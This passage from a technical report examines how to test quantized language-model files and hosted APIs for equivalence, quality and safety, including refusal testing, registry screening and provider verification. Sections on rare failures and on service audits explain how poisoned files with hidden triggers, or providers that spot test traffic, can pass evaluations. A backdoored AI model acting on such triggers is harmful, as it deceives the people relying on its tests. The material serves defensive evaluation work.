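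Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence avoids this cancellation by comparing all the probabilities at each position. If p is the reference's probability for a token and q the copy's, the divergence is Σ p ln(p/q), averaged over the text. It is zero only if the two versions assign identical probabilities throughout. But a larger divergence does not always mean that the most likely token changes more often. Suppose "Sorry" and "Sure" are the only possible first words of a reply. If the probability of "Sorry" falls from 0.95 to 0.88, the divergence is 0.029 and "Sorry" remains the likelier word. If it falls from 0.55 to 0.45, the divergence is only 0.020, but "Sure" becomes likelier.

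Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, measured this relationship on 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models. The share of positions where the likeliest token changed grew roughly with the square root of KL divergence, but the ratio between them varied fourfold across models and texts. KL divergence is therefore a poor guide to how one model compares with another. Total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, tracked the share of changed tokens almost one for one. In the example above, total variation is 0.07 for the first shift and 0.10 for the second, so it ranks them correctly.

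Even an accurate count of changed tokens does not show whether the answers got worse. In *Displacement Is Not Direction*, Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026) compared 28 GGUF versions of a Qwen model on coding, maths and other benchmarks. Across all 28, versions with higher KL divergence tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.72). Among the 17 versions closest to the original, KL divergence had zero correlation with scores, although it still correlated strongly with the number of changed outcomes (0.94). The zero is only tentative evidence that KL divergence and scores are unrelated in this group, because the researchers chose the cutoff so that the correlation below it would not be significant, and 17 files are too few to rule out a moderate correlation. KL divergence is still a good way to spot a badly degraded file.

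The less demanding measures reveal little about refusals if the text they are run on contains no harmful requests, and that text is usually an extract from Wikipedia. Of the four, only a direct safety test measures the behaviour in question. Matching the reference also does not by itself show that a model is safe, because the reference may be unsafe.

### Rare failures and deliberate triggers

Sometimes the question is whether a model ever does something, such as making a payment nobody asked for. Suppose a tester sees no failures in n independent prompts and wants 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.9999ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives

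n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999) = 29,956

or about 30,000 prompts. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 47,400. A perfect score on a test of 468 prompts, the number in Kadadekar's safety set, shows only that the failure rate is below about 0.64%, or 1 in 156.

The prompts must also be independent draws from the kind of use the tester wants to describe. Thirty thousand rewordings of 500 requests give much less evidence than 30,000 separate requests. The calculation also assumes that the judge recognizes every failure.

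Neither sample size protects against a deliberate trigger. Kübler and colleagues define accuracy as an average over a probability distribution of inputs, and the refusal and failure rates here are averages of the same kind. If a share t of that distribution contains the trigger, the chance of seeing it at least once in n prompts is 1 − (1 − t)ⁿ. When t is zero, that chance is zero however large n is. The tester's bound is still correct for prompts like those in the test, but the attacker can send the trigger at any time.

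Adding random phrases to the test hardly helps. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10¹⁶ four-word phrases, and 30,000 random guesses would cover about 3 in a trillion of them. The trigger can also be a tool that the test prompts never offer the model, as with Liu and Yan's checkpoint.

A poisoned copy could pass an equivalence test even if one of the test prompts contained the trigger. One changed answer in 4,282 moves the average by about 0.02 points, well within a one-point margin. To catch the poisoning, the tester would have to read that reply and recognize that it was more than the ordinary variation between versions.

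## Testing every distributed variant: coverage, cost and acceptance checks

An equivalence test compares the reference checkpoint with one copy, but a popular model has many. The most direct remedy is to test the copies people download. Proposals to do this differ mainly in which files they cover and who would test them.

| Files tested | Who could test them | What stays untested |
|---|---|---|
| Every file in a registry | The registry | Users' own settings, and files shared elsewhere |
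| Every quantization type from one publisher | The publisher | Other publishers' files of the same model |
| The most downloaded files | The registry or an outside evaluator | New uploads and specialized models with few users |
| Each file an organization adopts | The organization | Files that individuals run at home |

The first option involves a huge number of files, since Hugging Face alone hosted about 1.8 million GGUF files in April 2026. Some are duplicates, which a registry would need to test only once. For example, *Broken on Arrival*, the study of non-working files mentioned earlier, traced one Phi-3.5-mini file to four places. Two uploads on Hugging Face were byte-for-byte identical to Ollama's file, and a third had the same weights but different metadata.

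Testing one publisher's files is much more manageable. Kurt uploaded all 13 quantized files behind the published scores, so readers can run the same files. But the results may not apply to another publisher's files. Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak (2026), in *Saying, Not Knowing*, asked small models to define 429 rare English words. At Q2_K, Ollama's build of Llama 3.2 1B lost 61.1% of its correct definitions, while Unsloth's build lost 43.6%. Some of the difference existed before quantization, since the two 16-bit builds gave identical definitions for only 63 of the words.

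Testing the most downloaded files would protect the most people for a given amount of work. One Llama 3.2 repository in Ollama's library has over 81 million downloads. But the malicious repositories that Malspark found had so few downloads that a popularity cutoff would probably have excluded them all.

### A census of Ollama's official library

Aditi Patodiya, an independent researcher, came closest to testing an entire registry. Patodiya's *Broken on Arrival*, first published in September 2026 and later revised, tested 327 files that should have been able to write code. Twenty-two were popular community files from Hugging Face. The other 305 came from Ollama's official library and included every eligible file of up to 8 GB in 15 model lines.

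Patodiya first gave each model 15 short Python problems from HumanEval+, a benchmark of 164 programming tasks, and ran the code it wrote. Twenty-three working versions of Qwen2.5-Coder had solved all 15. A file became a suspect if it solved at most two, while high-precision versions of the same model typically solved at least eight. Patodiya then ran the suspects on all 164 tasks and classed a file as non-functional if it solved fewer than 10%.

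Seven official files (2.3%) were non-functional. Six solved none of the 164 tasks, and the other solved six. Four were versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B (one at Q2_K and three at Q3_K types), two were versions of Llama 3.2 1B, and one was Phi-3.5-mini at Q2_K. All seven were among the 48 official files that used Q2_K or Q3_K types and came from models with at most 4 billion parameters, a failure rate of about one in seven for that group.

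These files loaded normally and generated text at normal speed. When Patodiya asked for a one-line function that returns the length of a string, the Q3_K_M version of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B wrote an introduction, the function's first line and a description, but left out the function's body.

Patodiya's first explanation for the failures was wrong. In the September version, Patodiya compared the suspect Qwen and Phi files with files of the same quantization types from the uploader bartowski. Bartowski's files worked, so Patodiya concluded that Ollama's were defective conversions. But bartowski had used an importance matrix, and Ollama's files showed no sign of one. A GitHub user, mitoyosh, suggested that this difference might explain the failures.

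To check, Patodiya downloaded the original weights and quantized them without an importance matrix. For all five suspect Qwen and Phi files, the rebuilt weights matched Ollama's exactly and failed in the same way. Ollama's files had therefore been quantized correctly, but the method did not work for those models. Patodiya did not rebuild the two Llama files, whose checkpoint requires accepting a licence, so their failure remains unexplained.

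Adding an importance matrix, with nothing else changed, raised the Q2_K version of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B from 0 solved tasks to between 106 and 113, depending on the sample text. The Q3_K_M and Q3_K_L versions rose from 0 to between 76 and 89. Q3_K_S never exceeded 30, even with an importance matrix. Ollama's 4-bit version of the same model solved 132. The smaller Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B worked at all four quantization types without an importance matrix, so knowing the quantization method was not enough to predict the failures.

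The screen seems to miss few files that barely work. Patodiya ran further tasks on 66 official files that had passed it, and each file solved at least 17 of the 164 tasks. Some untested files could still be non-functional. Among the 223 files that were either randomly sampled or untested, the 95% upper limit was 22 non-functional files.

Comparing each file with its siblings also misses poor performance that all of them share. All 12 versions of deepseek-coder-1.3B, including the 16-bit one, each solved between one and six of the 15 problems, so none counted as suspect.

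### What the coding screen reveals about safety

A file that passes the coding screen could still have lost most of its refusals, as the worst copies in Kadadekar's study did without losing quality. A poisoned file could also pass, because Egashira and colleagues' attacks left general ability mostly intact. HumanEval+ checks whether code produces the right output, and code with a security flaw often produces it. If a hidden instruction in the template is triggered only by a particular phrase, 15 fixed programming problems are unlikely to contain that phrase.

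The screen can reveal some problems that also matter for safety. Two community files of deepseek-coder-6.7B came without a chat template, so the runtime used a generic format. They solved only 5 and 6 of the 15 problems, and 28 of their 30 answers continued into invented turns of conversation. With the right template, they went from solving 16 and 18 of 164 tasks to solving 98 and 101. The wrong format can also weaken refusals, so it is useful to detect a missing template with only 15 problems. Screening for function first also keeps gibberish out of the safety test, where an automatic judge may count it as harmful.

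A tester could build a similar screen from 15 harmful requests, but it would detect only severe damage. If the model refused all 15, the tester could conclude with 95% confidence only that it complies with fewer than about 18% of such requests. The screen would probably expose the largest losses Kadadekar measured, but it could not reliably distinguish a 12-point loss from ordinary variation.

### What the testing would cost

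Benjamin Marie, who evaluates GGUF files for the newsletter The Kaitchup, has published some of the few available figures on cost. His *Lessons from GGUF Evaluations* reports that testing each file of two very large models, Qwen3.5 397B and MiniMax M2.5, took about 10 to 20 hours on rented H200 processors at $2.59 an hour. Each test covered only 750 questions on knowledge, science, coding and maths.

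Testing GGUF files is slow mainly because llama.cpp slows down badly when it handles many requests at once. In *Summary of Qwen3.5 GGUF Evaluations + My Evaluation Method*, Marie (2026) considered running the files in vLLM, which is much faster with its usual formats. But vLLM's support for GGUF is experimental and slow, and its results might differ from what llama.cpp users see. Converting the files back to a format that vLLM handles well produces slightly different models, so the test would no longer cover the files people run.

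One published repository offers 23 quantization types of a single model. The table estimates the cost of testing that many types of a large model at Marie's speed and price.

| What gets tested | Runs | Processor hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One file in one configuration | 1 | 10–20 | $26–$52 |
| All 23 types | 23 | 230–460 | $600–$1,200 |
| All 23 types in three runtimes, with two templates | 138 | 1,380–2,760 | $3,600–$7,100 |
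| The same, at two temperatures | 276 | 2,760–5,520 | $7,100–$14,300 |

These estimates assume one processor per run and the same speed in every runtime. They exclude staff time, AI judges and tests of the reference checkpoint. Testing a file too large for one processor would cost more, while testing a small model would cost far less. Refusals in safety tests are usually shorter than the worked maths solutions in Marie's benchmarks, but showing equivalence within 2 points could take about 3,000 prompts, four times as many as Marie used.

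Testers cannot save much by testing one model and generalizing to others. Marie found that Qwen3.5 397B performed almost as well at 2 bits as it did unquantized, but even some 4-bit versions of MiniMax M2.5 were far worse than the original. The quantization approach was broadly the same for both models. Singh and colleagues likewise conclude that "validation must be per artifact".

A cheap first test can save money by catching bad files early. Marie starts with Math500, a fairly easy set of maths problems. If a recent model's score drops by more than 3%, Marie reruns the test a few times and usually stops testing the file if the drop persists. A pass is much weaker evidence, because Qwen3.5 models stayed roughly level on Math500 even at 2 bits, although most of them did noticeably worse on harder benchmarks at that precision.

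A quick functional screen looks affordable for a registry. *Broken on Arrival* reports a median of 30 seconds per file, excluding the download. At that speed, screening all 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face would take 15,000 hours and cost about $22,000 at the $1.49 an hour that Marie paid for a GH200, another powerful processor. The true figure would be higher, because the 30-second median came from files of at most 8 GB and many models would need different questions. A one-hour safety test of every file would cost about $2.7 million at the same hourly rate, which is hard to justify for files that hardly anyone uses.

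Uploaders have little reason to spend even the smaller amounts. According to The Kaitchup, they race to publish the first GGUF version of a new model, and early files get many downloads. An uploader who spent a week testing would lose those downloads to someone who skipped the tests.

### A staged acceptance procedure

An organization about to adopt a file can keep testing costs down by running the cheapest checks first and stopping if one fails.

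1. Check the file's integrity. Compare its hash with the publisher's, read the chat template, and look for missing tokenizer information or unexplained data after the weights.
2. Run a smoke test, a short set of easy tasks that a working model should pass, in the runtime and with the template that the organization will use.
3. Compare the file with the reference checkpoint on the organization's own kinds of task, under identical settings, and count changed outcomes in each direction.
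4. Test safety directly with harmful requests, and with harmless requests that resemble them. Use the languages, system prompt and tools that the organization will use.
5. Repeat the relevant tests whenever the file, template, runtime, settings or hardware changes.

The third and fifth steps follow the validation protocol in *Inference for Reasoning Models*. It starts from the tasks the model will perform and limits a file's approval to the software, hardware and tasks that were tested. It also recommends repeating small or noisy evaluations with different random seeds. The protocol measures quality, speed and memory use, so the organization must add the safety tests.

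The fourth step is still necessary after a good result in the third step or on Kadadekar's refusal-template screen. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* itself warns against treating that screen as a general safety certificate.

Comparing the file with the reference is often the hardest step. Qwen3.5 397B needs about 800 GB of memory unquantized, and people choose a compressed file because they lack that much. An organization could rent the hardware for a single run, or use the reference's individual answers if an evaluator has published them with the prompts and settings. If it can do neither, it can still test whether the file meets a fixed standard, such as a maximum number of harmful replies. That matters more than matching the reference when deciding whether to use the file. Without the comparison, though, the organization cannot assume that published safety results for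 the reference apply to its copy.

The fifth step matters because publishers often replace files without changing their names. Marie notes that Unsloth and bartowski have updated files since the evaluations. They reported better perplexity or KL divergence for the new versions, but Marie's benchmark scores are for the old ones. Some changes need only a partial retest. If only the template has changed, for example, the tester can skip comparing weights but should read the new template and repeat the smoke and safety tests.

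### Who would run the tests

Developers can fairly object that they cannot test files that other people make, possibly months after the release. But before release, a developer can quantize its own checkpoint with standard tools and test the common quantization types. These tests would show whether the model is unusually fragile, though not how a file made by someone else behaves.

A registry is better placed, because every file passes through it before users can download it. Patodiya proposes an acceptance gate for Ollama's library. The registry would first compare the file's perplexity with that of a 16-bit version, if one exists, and then run the 15 coding problems. A file with normal perplexity that solved at least nine would go online. Most other files would have to solve 17 of the 164 tasks. If a file was suspect, the registry would rebuild it to find the cause, try a version with an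 importance matrix, and withhold that quantization type if the new version also failed.

Ollama, which chooses what goes into its official library, could adopt such a gate more easily than Hugging Face, which accepts uploads from anyone. Hugging Face could instead label files as tested or untested, so new models could still appear without delay. Quantization software can also block some bad files before anyone uploads them. llama.cpp does not produce its lowest-bit types without an importance matrix, but it exempts Q2_K and the Q3_K types, and all seven failures in the census were files of these exempt types.

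A registry's test would have to be the same for everyone and would probably be public, so an attacker could check that a malicious file passed before uploading it. The registry also cannot know what system prompt, tools or settings people will use, whereas an organization that adopts the file knows its own. The organization needs to test only one quantization type in one configuration, which might cost less than $100 in computing time at Marie's rates, even for a large model. Most people who run a model at home will never test it, so they depend on the registry or the publisher.

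No registry or government agency appears to run direct safety tests on every quantized file it distributes or evaluates. Patodiya found no documented functional tests at the registries in the study. Ollama served the five rebuilt failures unchanged from August to October 2026, without a warning on their pages. Partial efforts include Unsloth's plan, reported by Marie, to publish perplexity and KL divergence more systematically, and Moonshot AI's tool for checking companies that host its models.

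### Accuracy rules in MLPerf

Hardware makers already have to keep quantized models close to a reference when they compete on speed in MLPerf, a family of benchmarks run by the industry consortium MLCommons. A company could gain speed by compressing a model so heavily that its answers got worse, so the rules set a minimum accuracy. For Llama 3.1 8B, MLCommons requires entries in the main "closed" division to reach 99% of the 16-bit reference's score on summarizing news articles. Companies do enter heavily quantized models. AMD, for example, used a 4-bit version of Llama 2 70B in a 2026 round.

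MLPerf also limits how companies can quantize. According to *MLPerf Mobile Inference Benchmark* (2020), entrants must start from a fixed full-precision model, cannot retrain it, and may calibrate it only with an approved sample, typically of 500 items. A registry could similarly require uploaders to name the checkpoint and calibration text they used, which would have made the cause of the Qwen failures much easier to find.

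A more recent rule addresses the risk that a company might measure accuracy in one configuration and speed in another. MLCommons (2026) measures GPT-OSS 120B's accuracy on hard reasoning problems and its speed on article summaries, so it added a test that checks accuracy while the system runs in its speed configuration. This test uses only one of the three accuracy datasets because running all three would take too many resources. Another check requires the average answer length to stay within 10% of the reference's. Safety evaluators could similarly repeat a small part of their full test on the configuration people use.

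The approach also extends to personal computers. MLCommons' *AI benchmark for personal computers* describes MLPerf Client, which measures quality by the score on MMLU, a knowledge test. According to Tech Field Day's account of a talk about the benchmark, hardware makers could quantize the model to 4 bits if it still met the MMLU threshold. The MLCommons (2026) announcement of version 1.6 lists llama.cpp among the supported runtimes, so the benchmark covers software that many people use at home.

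MLPerf is a less useful guide to how strict a safety rule should be. In *MLPerf Automotive*, Shojaei, Djurdjevic and colleagues (2025) require 99.9% of the reference's accuracy for two models that analyse camera images, 99% for two more complex driving models, and 95% for Llama 3.1 8B as an in-car assistant, because they do not consider that task safety-critical. Varying the tolerance with the possible harm makes sense. But they also considered what quantization could achieve, and chose 99% for the two complex models after published quantized versions fell short of 99.9%. A safety threshold set this way could allow whatever damage current methods cause.

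A copy can also keep most of the reference's score and still give many more harmful replies. Suppose a reference checkpoint refuses 92% of harmful requests and complies with the other 80 in every 1,000. A copy that kept 99% of that refusal rate would comply with about 89, and one that kept 95% would comply with 126, over 50% more than the reference. Marie avoids this problem in capability tests by reporting the increase in errors, so that a fall in accuracy from 90% to 85% counts as 50% more errors. A safety rule could likewise limit the increase in harmful replies, instead of requiring a copy to keep a given share of the reference's refusals.

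## Checking a hosted model whose weights cannot be inspected

Running Kimi K2 with 8-bit weights and a long context takes at least 16 graphics processors, according to a Moonshot AI guide cited in *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026). Most users of such large models therefore send their requests over the internet to a hosting company's API. The company chooses the precision, runtime, template and default settings. The user has no file to hash, and so cannot directly check that the company is running the model named in its catalogue.

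A user can still gather some evidence from the replies by comparing benchmark scores with the developer's, checking whether tool calls are valid, examining token probabilities if the host returns them, and testing statistically whether two sets of replies came from the same model. 4-bit weights alone do not prove that a host has altered the model. The official weights of Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.6*, for example, are 4-bit.

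### Benchmark scores across providers

OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025. Within days, the testing company Artificial Analysis had run the AIME 2025 maths competition 32 times on each of several providers. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) lists median scores ranging from 93.3% at six providers to 80.0% at Microsoft Azure and 36.7% at CompactifAI. CompactifAI sells heavily compressed models, which probably explains its score. Azure scored lower because it used an old version of vLLM that ignored the reasoning-effort setting, so every request ran at medium effort instead of high. Microsoft fixed this, and by 20 August Azure also scored 93.3%.

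*Provider Variance* (Clark, 2025) reports that the gap between providers had narrowed considerably by September. Clark works for OpenRouter, which passes users' requests on to many hosting companies. OpenRouter has since replaced occasional comparisons with continuous ones. According to its *Auto Exacto* documentation, it repeatedly runs two benchmarks, one of science questions and one of airline customer service with tools, on every endpoint (one provider's service for one model) of the models it has enrolled. It publishes the scores and, for requests that use tools, moves endpoints with unusually low scores down its list. The cutoff depends on the median score in roughly the first three weeks of testing, so a fault that most providers shared from the start could pass as normal.

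In *Auto Exacto*, OpenRouter's March 2026 announcement of the system, Oliva reports that the share of requests with invalid tool calls fell from about 8% to about 1% for GLM-4.7 and GLM-5. Oliva attributes most such errors to the software that extracts tool calls from the model's text, and had seen no measurable effect from quantization alone. That finding covers only tool calls, and OpenRouter depends commercially on the providers it assesses.

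### The Kimi Vendor Verifier

After Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking, users often reported benchmark scores that looked wrong. Moonshot's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* (2026) reports that the company traced many of these scores to wrong sampler settings, so it made its own API enforce a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 in thinking mode. But third-party services then scored very differently from Moonshot's own on another benchmark, and further tests showed that such differences were widespread.

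Moonshot released the Kimi Vendor Verifier alongside Kimi K2.6 so that anyone could check a service. It has six parts.

| Check | What it tests | Score of Moonshot's own API |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-verification | Whether the service enforces the required settings; it must pass before the other checks run | – |
| OCRBench | Basic image handling, in about five minutes | 91.0 |
| MMMU Pro Vision | How the service prepares varied images for the model | 78.8 |
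| AIME 2025 | Long answers, which can reveal quantization damage and memory-handling bugs that short tests miss | 98.4 |
| K2VV ToolCall | Whether the model calls tools at the right times and in the right format | Serves as the reference |
| SWE-Bench | Complete programming tasks; Moonshot has not released this part | – |

The full set took about 15 hours on two servers with eight NVIDIA H20 processors each, or 240 processor-hours. That figure applies to testing a model on one's own machines. A customer testing someone else's service would pay for tokens instead.

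The tool-call check comes from an earlier project, Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier*, which sends 4,000 requests to a service and to Moonshot's API. Precision (P) is the share of the service's tool calls made on requests where Moonshot's API also called a tool. Recall (R) is the share of Moonshot's tool calls that the service also made. The agreement score combines them:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Because sampling is random, Moonshot's own API averaged only 84% when the company compared it with itself on the September 2025 version of Kimi K2. Moonshot therefore accepts any score above 80%. It also counts how many tool calls match the format specified in the request. The table shows some of its results for that model from 15 November 2025.

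| Service | Agreement (F1) | Tool calls made | Valid calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | – | 1,274 | 100% |
| Fireworks | 80% or more | 1,453 | 100% |
| DeepInfra | 80% or more | 1,365 | 100% |
| vLLM, run directly | 80% or more | 1,325 | 76.0% |
| Together | 80% or more | 1,266 | 72.0% |
| Groq | 69.5% | 1,042 | 100% |
| Nebius | 50.6% | 644 | 84.5% |

Together's model called tools at about the right times, but more than a quarter of its calls were invalid. Groq's calls were all valid, but it called tools on different requests than Moonshot's API did.

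The vLLM result had been far worse at first. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* reports only 218 valid calls in the initial run, compared with 1,286 from Moonshot's API. The main cause was that vLLM left out the marker that opens the assistant's turn. As a security precaution, vLLM passes a template only the options it explicitly declares, and Kimi's template had not declared the option that adds this marker. vLLM also converted empty messages into a list, which the template then printed into the prompt as raw text. Finally, vLLM discarded some usable calls because their identifiers were slightly misformatted.

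Moonshot corrected the template, and valid calls rose to 1,007, but 318 calls still failed, some because the model called tools the request did not offer. Moonshot's API prevents this by restricting which tokens the model can generate, and vLLM had no such safeguard. At Together and three other hosts, 72% to 73% of calls were valid, close to the result for SGLang, another open-source runtime, so these hosts may have lacked the safeguard too.

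None of these fixes changed the weights, so a low score on the verifier is weak evidence of quantization. A high score shows that a service resembles Moonshot's own, including the extra software around the model. Moonshot now gives hosting companies early access to new models so they can find such faults before release. NVIDIA reports using the verifier to evaluate Kimi K2.5.

### Testing whether two sets of replies come from the same model

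A benchmark needs questions with answers that a program can mark. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, proposed a test that works with any prompts. The tester sends the same prompts several times to the hosted service and to a trusted copy of the model, then counts the positions at which two replies to the same prompt have the same token. Let A be the average count for two replies from the trusted copy, B for two from the service, and C for one from each. The test statistic, an estimate of the maximum mean discrepancy, is

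A + B − 2C

If both sets come from the same model, the three averages should be about equal and the statistic close to zero. Suppose the trusted copy replies "the red car" and "the red bus", while the service replies "the old car" and "the old bus". Two replies from the same source match in two positions, so A and B are both 2. Of the four pairs with one reply from each source, two match in two positions and two match in one, so C is 1.5 and the statistic is 1.

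To see whether chance could explain this, the tester can pool the replies, then repeatedly split them at random into two new groups and recalculate the result. The p-value is the share of splits that give a result at least as large as the original. There are only three ways to split four replies into two pairs, and two of them give 1, so the p-value is 0.67. These replies are therefore no evidence of a difference.

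Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts with an average of ten replies each. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the test had a median 77.4% chance of flagging a quantized or watermarked model. In summer 2024 they tested 31 endpoints for four Llama models, and 11 differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions of Meta's weights. Each audit cost less than $1. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from the original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

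Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) had less success with this test. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, they found that its power against quantized versions of smaller models stayed below 20% and was usually near 5%, about the rate expected from false alarms alone. They also measured large differences between copies of the same model at a reputable provider, so a positive result may reflect the runtime.

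Token probabilities contain more information than the tokens themselves. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly sent the single letter "x" and compared the average log-probabilities of the reply's first token at different times. Checking an endpoint every hour would cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' test. But only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter returned these probabilities.

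For the rest, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for prompts on which the two most likely first tokens are almost tied, because a tiny change in the model can then alter which one appears at temperature 0. The method costs about one-thirtieth as much as earlier text-only tests. Both methods detect changes since the first measurement, so they would not detect a quantized copy that a provider had served from the beginning.

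Three tests from 2026 address that problem. Wu and colleagues send the same prompt many times, ask for a one-token reply, and compare how often each token appears with the official API's probabilities. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) considers a provider that answers only some requests with a 4-bit copy. With a suitable prompt, 42% of the copy's replies looked suspicious. If the copy answers 10% of requests, suspicious replies from the copy make up 4.2% of all replies, and the tester needs 72 queries for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A reliable verdict would take more queries, because about 5% of the original model's replies also look suspicious. With a more predictable prompt, the copy's replies hardly stood out.

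*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses the claimed model's weights to calculate how surprising each reply is. An unusual temperature shifts these scores across the whole batch, while a substitute model produces individual replies that remain very surprising. The test therefore finds the temperature that best fits the batch, then counts the replies that are still very surprising. On 26 ordinary endpoints, the false alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%.

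| Test | Queries per check | Detection result |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | About 250 | Median power of 77% against quantized and watermarked models |
| Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues | 10 before and 10 after a change | Ranked a slightly altered model above an unaltered one 91.5% of the time |
| Wu and colleagues | 600 | Flagged all six third-party DeepSeek services, but not the official one |
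| Zhang and colleagues | 72 | 95% chance of a suspicious reply from a 4-bit copy answering 10% of requests |
| Mei and colleagues | 200 | Power of at least 69% in 13 of 16 settings, with another model answering 10% of requests |

The results are not directly comparable, because the tests detect different kinds of change. Mei and colleagues count 8-bit and 4-bit weights as legitimate, and endpoints that openly used a 4-bit format passed their test on short replies. Passing is therefore evidence that a service runs the right model, but not that it runs the model at full precision. Wu and colleagues' test is stricter, but it does not distinguish quantization from a different runtime or checkpoint. *Token Arena* (2026), a benchmark of hosted services, labels endpoints with low similarity scores "quantized or modified", which does not identify the cause either.

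### How a faithful-looking service can still differ

A provider that recognizes test traffic can answer it with the right model and send other requests to a cheaper one. No test of outputs can catch a provider that recognizes the test every time. Moonshot has published half of its tool-call test set, so a dishonest host could look for those requests. An hourly message of "x" would also be easy to spot. Secret prompts help only until the provider learns to recognize them. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, make recognition harder by sending ordinary user questions, once each. According to Wu and colleagues, that test takes 100 queries to the provider and 10,000 replies generated locally.

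An honest provider may also change the model after a test. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints for over four months and detected about 2.2 changes per endpoint per year at Fireworks and 0.9 at Nebius. A safety result for a hosted model therefore needs a date, and continuous monitoring can show when to repeat the test.

Most of these checks also do not measure safety. Neither the Kimi Vendor Verifier nor OpenRouter's two benchmarks test whether a model refuses harmful requests, and Kadadekar's results show that good quality scores cannot replace a refusal test. A statistical test on harmful prompts could show that the replies had changed, but not whether they had become more dangerous. An evaluator can instead send harmful requests to the service and score the replies, as with a local file. The result includes the effect of any system prompt or filter the provider has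 added.

### What secure hardware would add

Cai and colleagues' findings are one reason researchers have proposed attestation, in which the provider's hardware produces signed evidence of what it is running. Some processors can run a program in a protected area designed to stop the machine's operator from reading or altering it. The processor hashes the program and the weights as they load, then signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built in. The user checks the signature, compares the hash with that of a file they trust, and sends requests over an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected area. Recognizing a test would no longer help a dishonest provider, because the attested program would answer every request on that connection.

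The hash would have to cover the runtime, template and default settings as well as the weights. Users would still have to trust the manufacturer and the security of its keys. If the provider quantized the model itself, the hash would not match the developer's release, and users would need separate evidence of how the provider made the file. Attestation would let users know whether a safety test of a particular file applies to the service they are using, but it cannot show that the model is safe.

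Other methods need the provider's cooperation but no special hardware. If the provider shares its sampling seed, a verifier with the same weights can check individual replies instead of comparing distributions. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach. A cryptographic proof could in principle establish that a particular model produced a reply, but Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove a single prediction by a small image classifier.

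## Who makes the quantized files: developers, curators and anonymous uploaders

The usual advice for people who can't test a quantized file themselves is to get it from a trusted party rather than an account they don't know. The trusted party might be the model's developer, a known curator such as Unsloth or bartowski, or Ollama's official library. Whether the advice works depends on what these parties do before they publish a file and how they respond when someone finds a fault in it.

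### Files from the developer

Some developers quantize the finished model and publish the versions that work. Qwen, for example, leaves out the quantization types that fail. Others use quantization-aware training, which prepares the model for rounding. The software keeps a high-precision copy of each weight but uses a rounded version whenever the model computes an answer. It then adjusts the high-precision copy as if the rounding had not happened, because a small change to a weight usually has no effect after rounding. In the earlier 4-bit example, 0.137 and 0.138 both become 0.12, so switching between them doesn't change the output or show which way to adjust the weight. After many such adjustments, the weights work well once rounded.

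Google used quantization-aware training for its Gemma 3 models in 2025. It trained them for about 5,000 extra steps to reproduce the full-precision model's token probabilities, and reported that this reduced the perplexity increase from quantizing to Q4_0 by 54%. However, perplexity can miss changes in refusals. The extra training also changed the weights, so safety results for the original Gemma 3 checkpoints do not automatically apply to these versions. The benefit may shrink if someone converts them to another quantization type, because the weights then round to different values from those used in training.

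Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3 in this way before releasing it, so the reference checkpoint is itself a 4-bit model. Its format, MXFP4, stores each weight as 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with a plus or minus sign, and multiplies it by a scale shared by 32 weights. According to Moonshot's model card, reproduced in vessl's *Kimi-K3-W4AFP8*, the company used 4-bit weights from supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) onward. Any safety training at that stage or later therefore took place with the rounding in effect. The published scores also apply to the weights that people download. An organization that runs the file unchanged has to account only for differences in the runtime, template and settings.

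### Files from known curators

Unsloth is one of the best-known publishers of GGUF files. Its model card *Kimi-K2-Instruct-GGUF* covers compressed copies of an earlier Moonshot model, in sizes from 1 to 16 bits. Unsloth claims "superior accuracy" for its method and recommends any of its 2-bit "XL" files or larger, but the card gives no score for any compressed file. The benchmark tables further down are Moonshot's results for the original model. The card doesn't label them that way, so someone choosing a 2-bit file could easily mistake the 89.5% on MMLU for that file's score.

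Ollama discloses little about how the files in its official library were made. When llama.cpp quantizes a model with an importance matrix, it records this in the file's metadata. The files that failed the coding screen had no such record, so Patodiya had to infer that Ollama had not used an importance matrix for them.

Curators also differ in how they handle faults. In 2024 llama.cpp's maintainers discovered that many older GGUF files did not name their pre-tokenizer, so the runtime used a default rule that was wrong "in almost all cases". Ollama users reported affected models. Two years later, *Broken on Arrival* found that 26 of the 305 official Ollama files in its census still lacked the information. Fourteen worked anyway. The other 12 were the low-scoring versions of deepseek-coder-1.3B. The default rule changed 6% to 8% of their prompt tokens, mostly in indentation and spacing, which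 matter in Python. Patodiya could not establish whether this caused the low scores.

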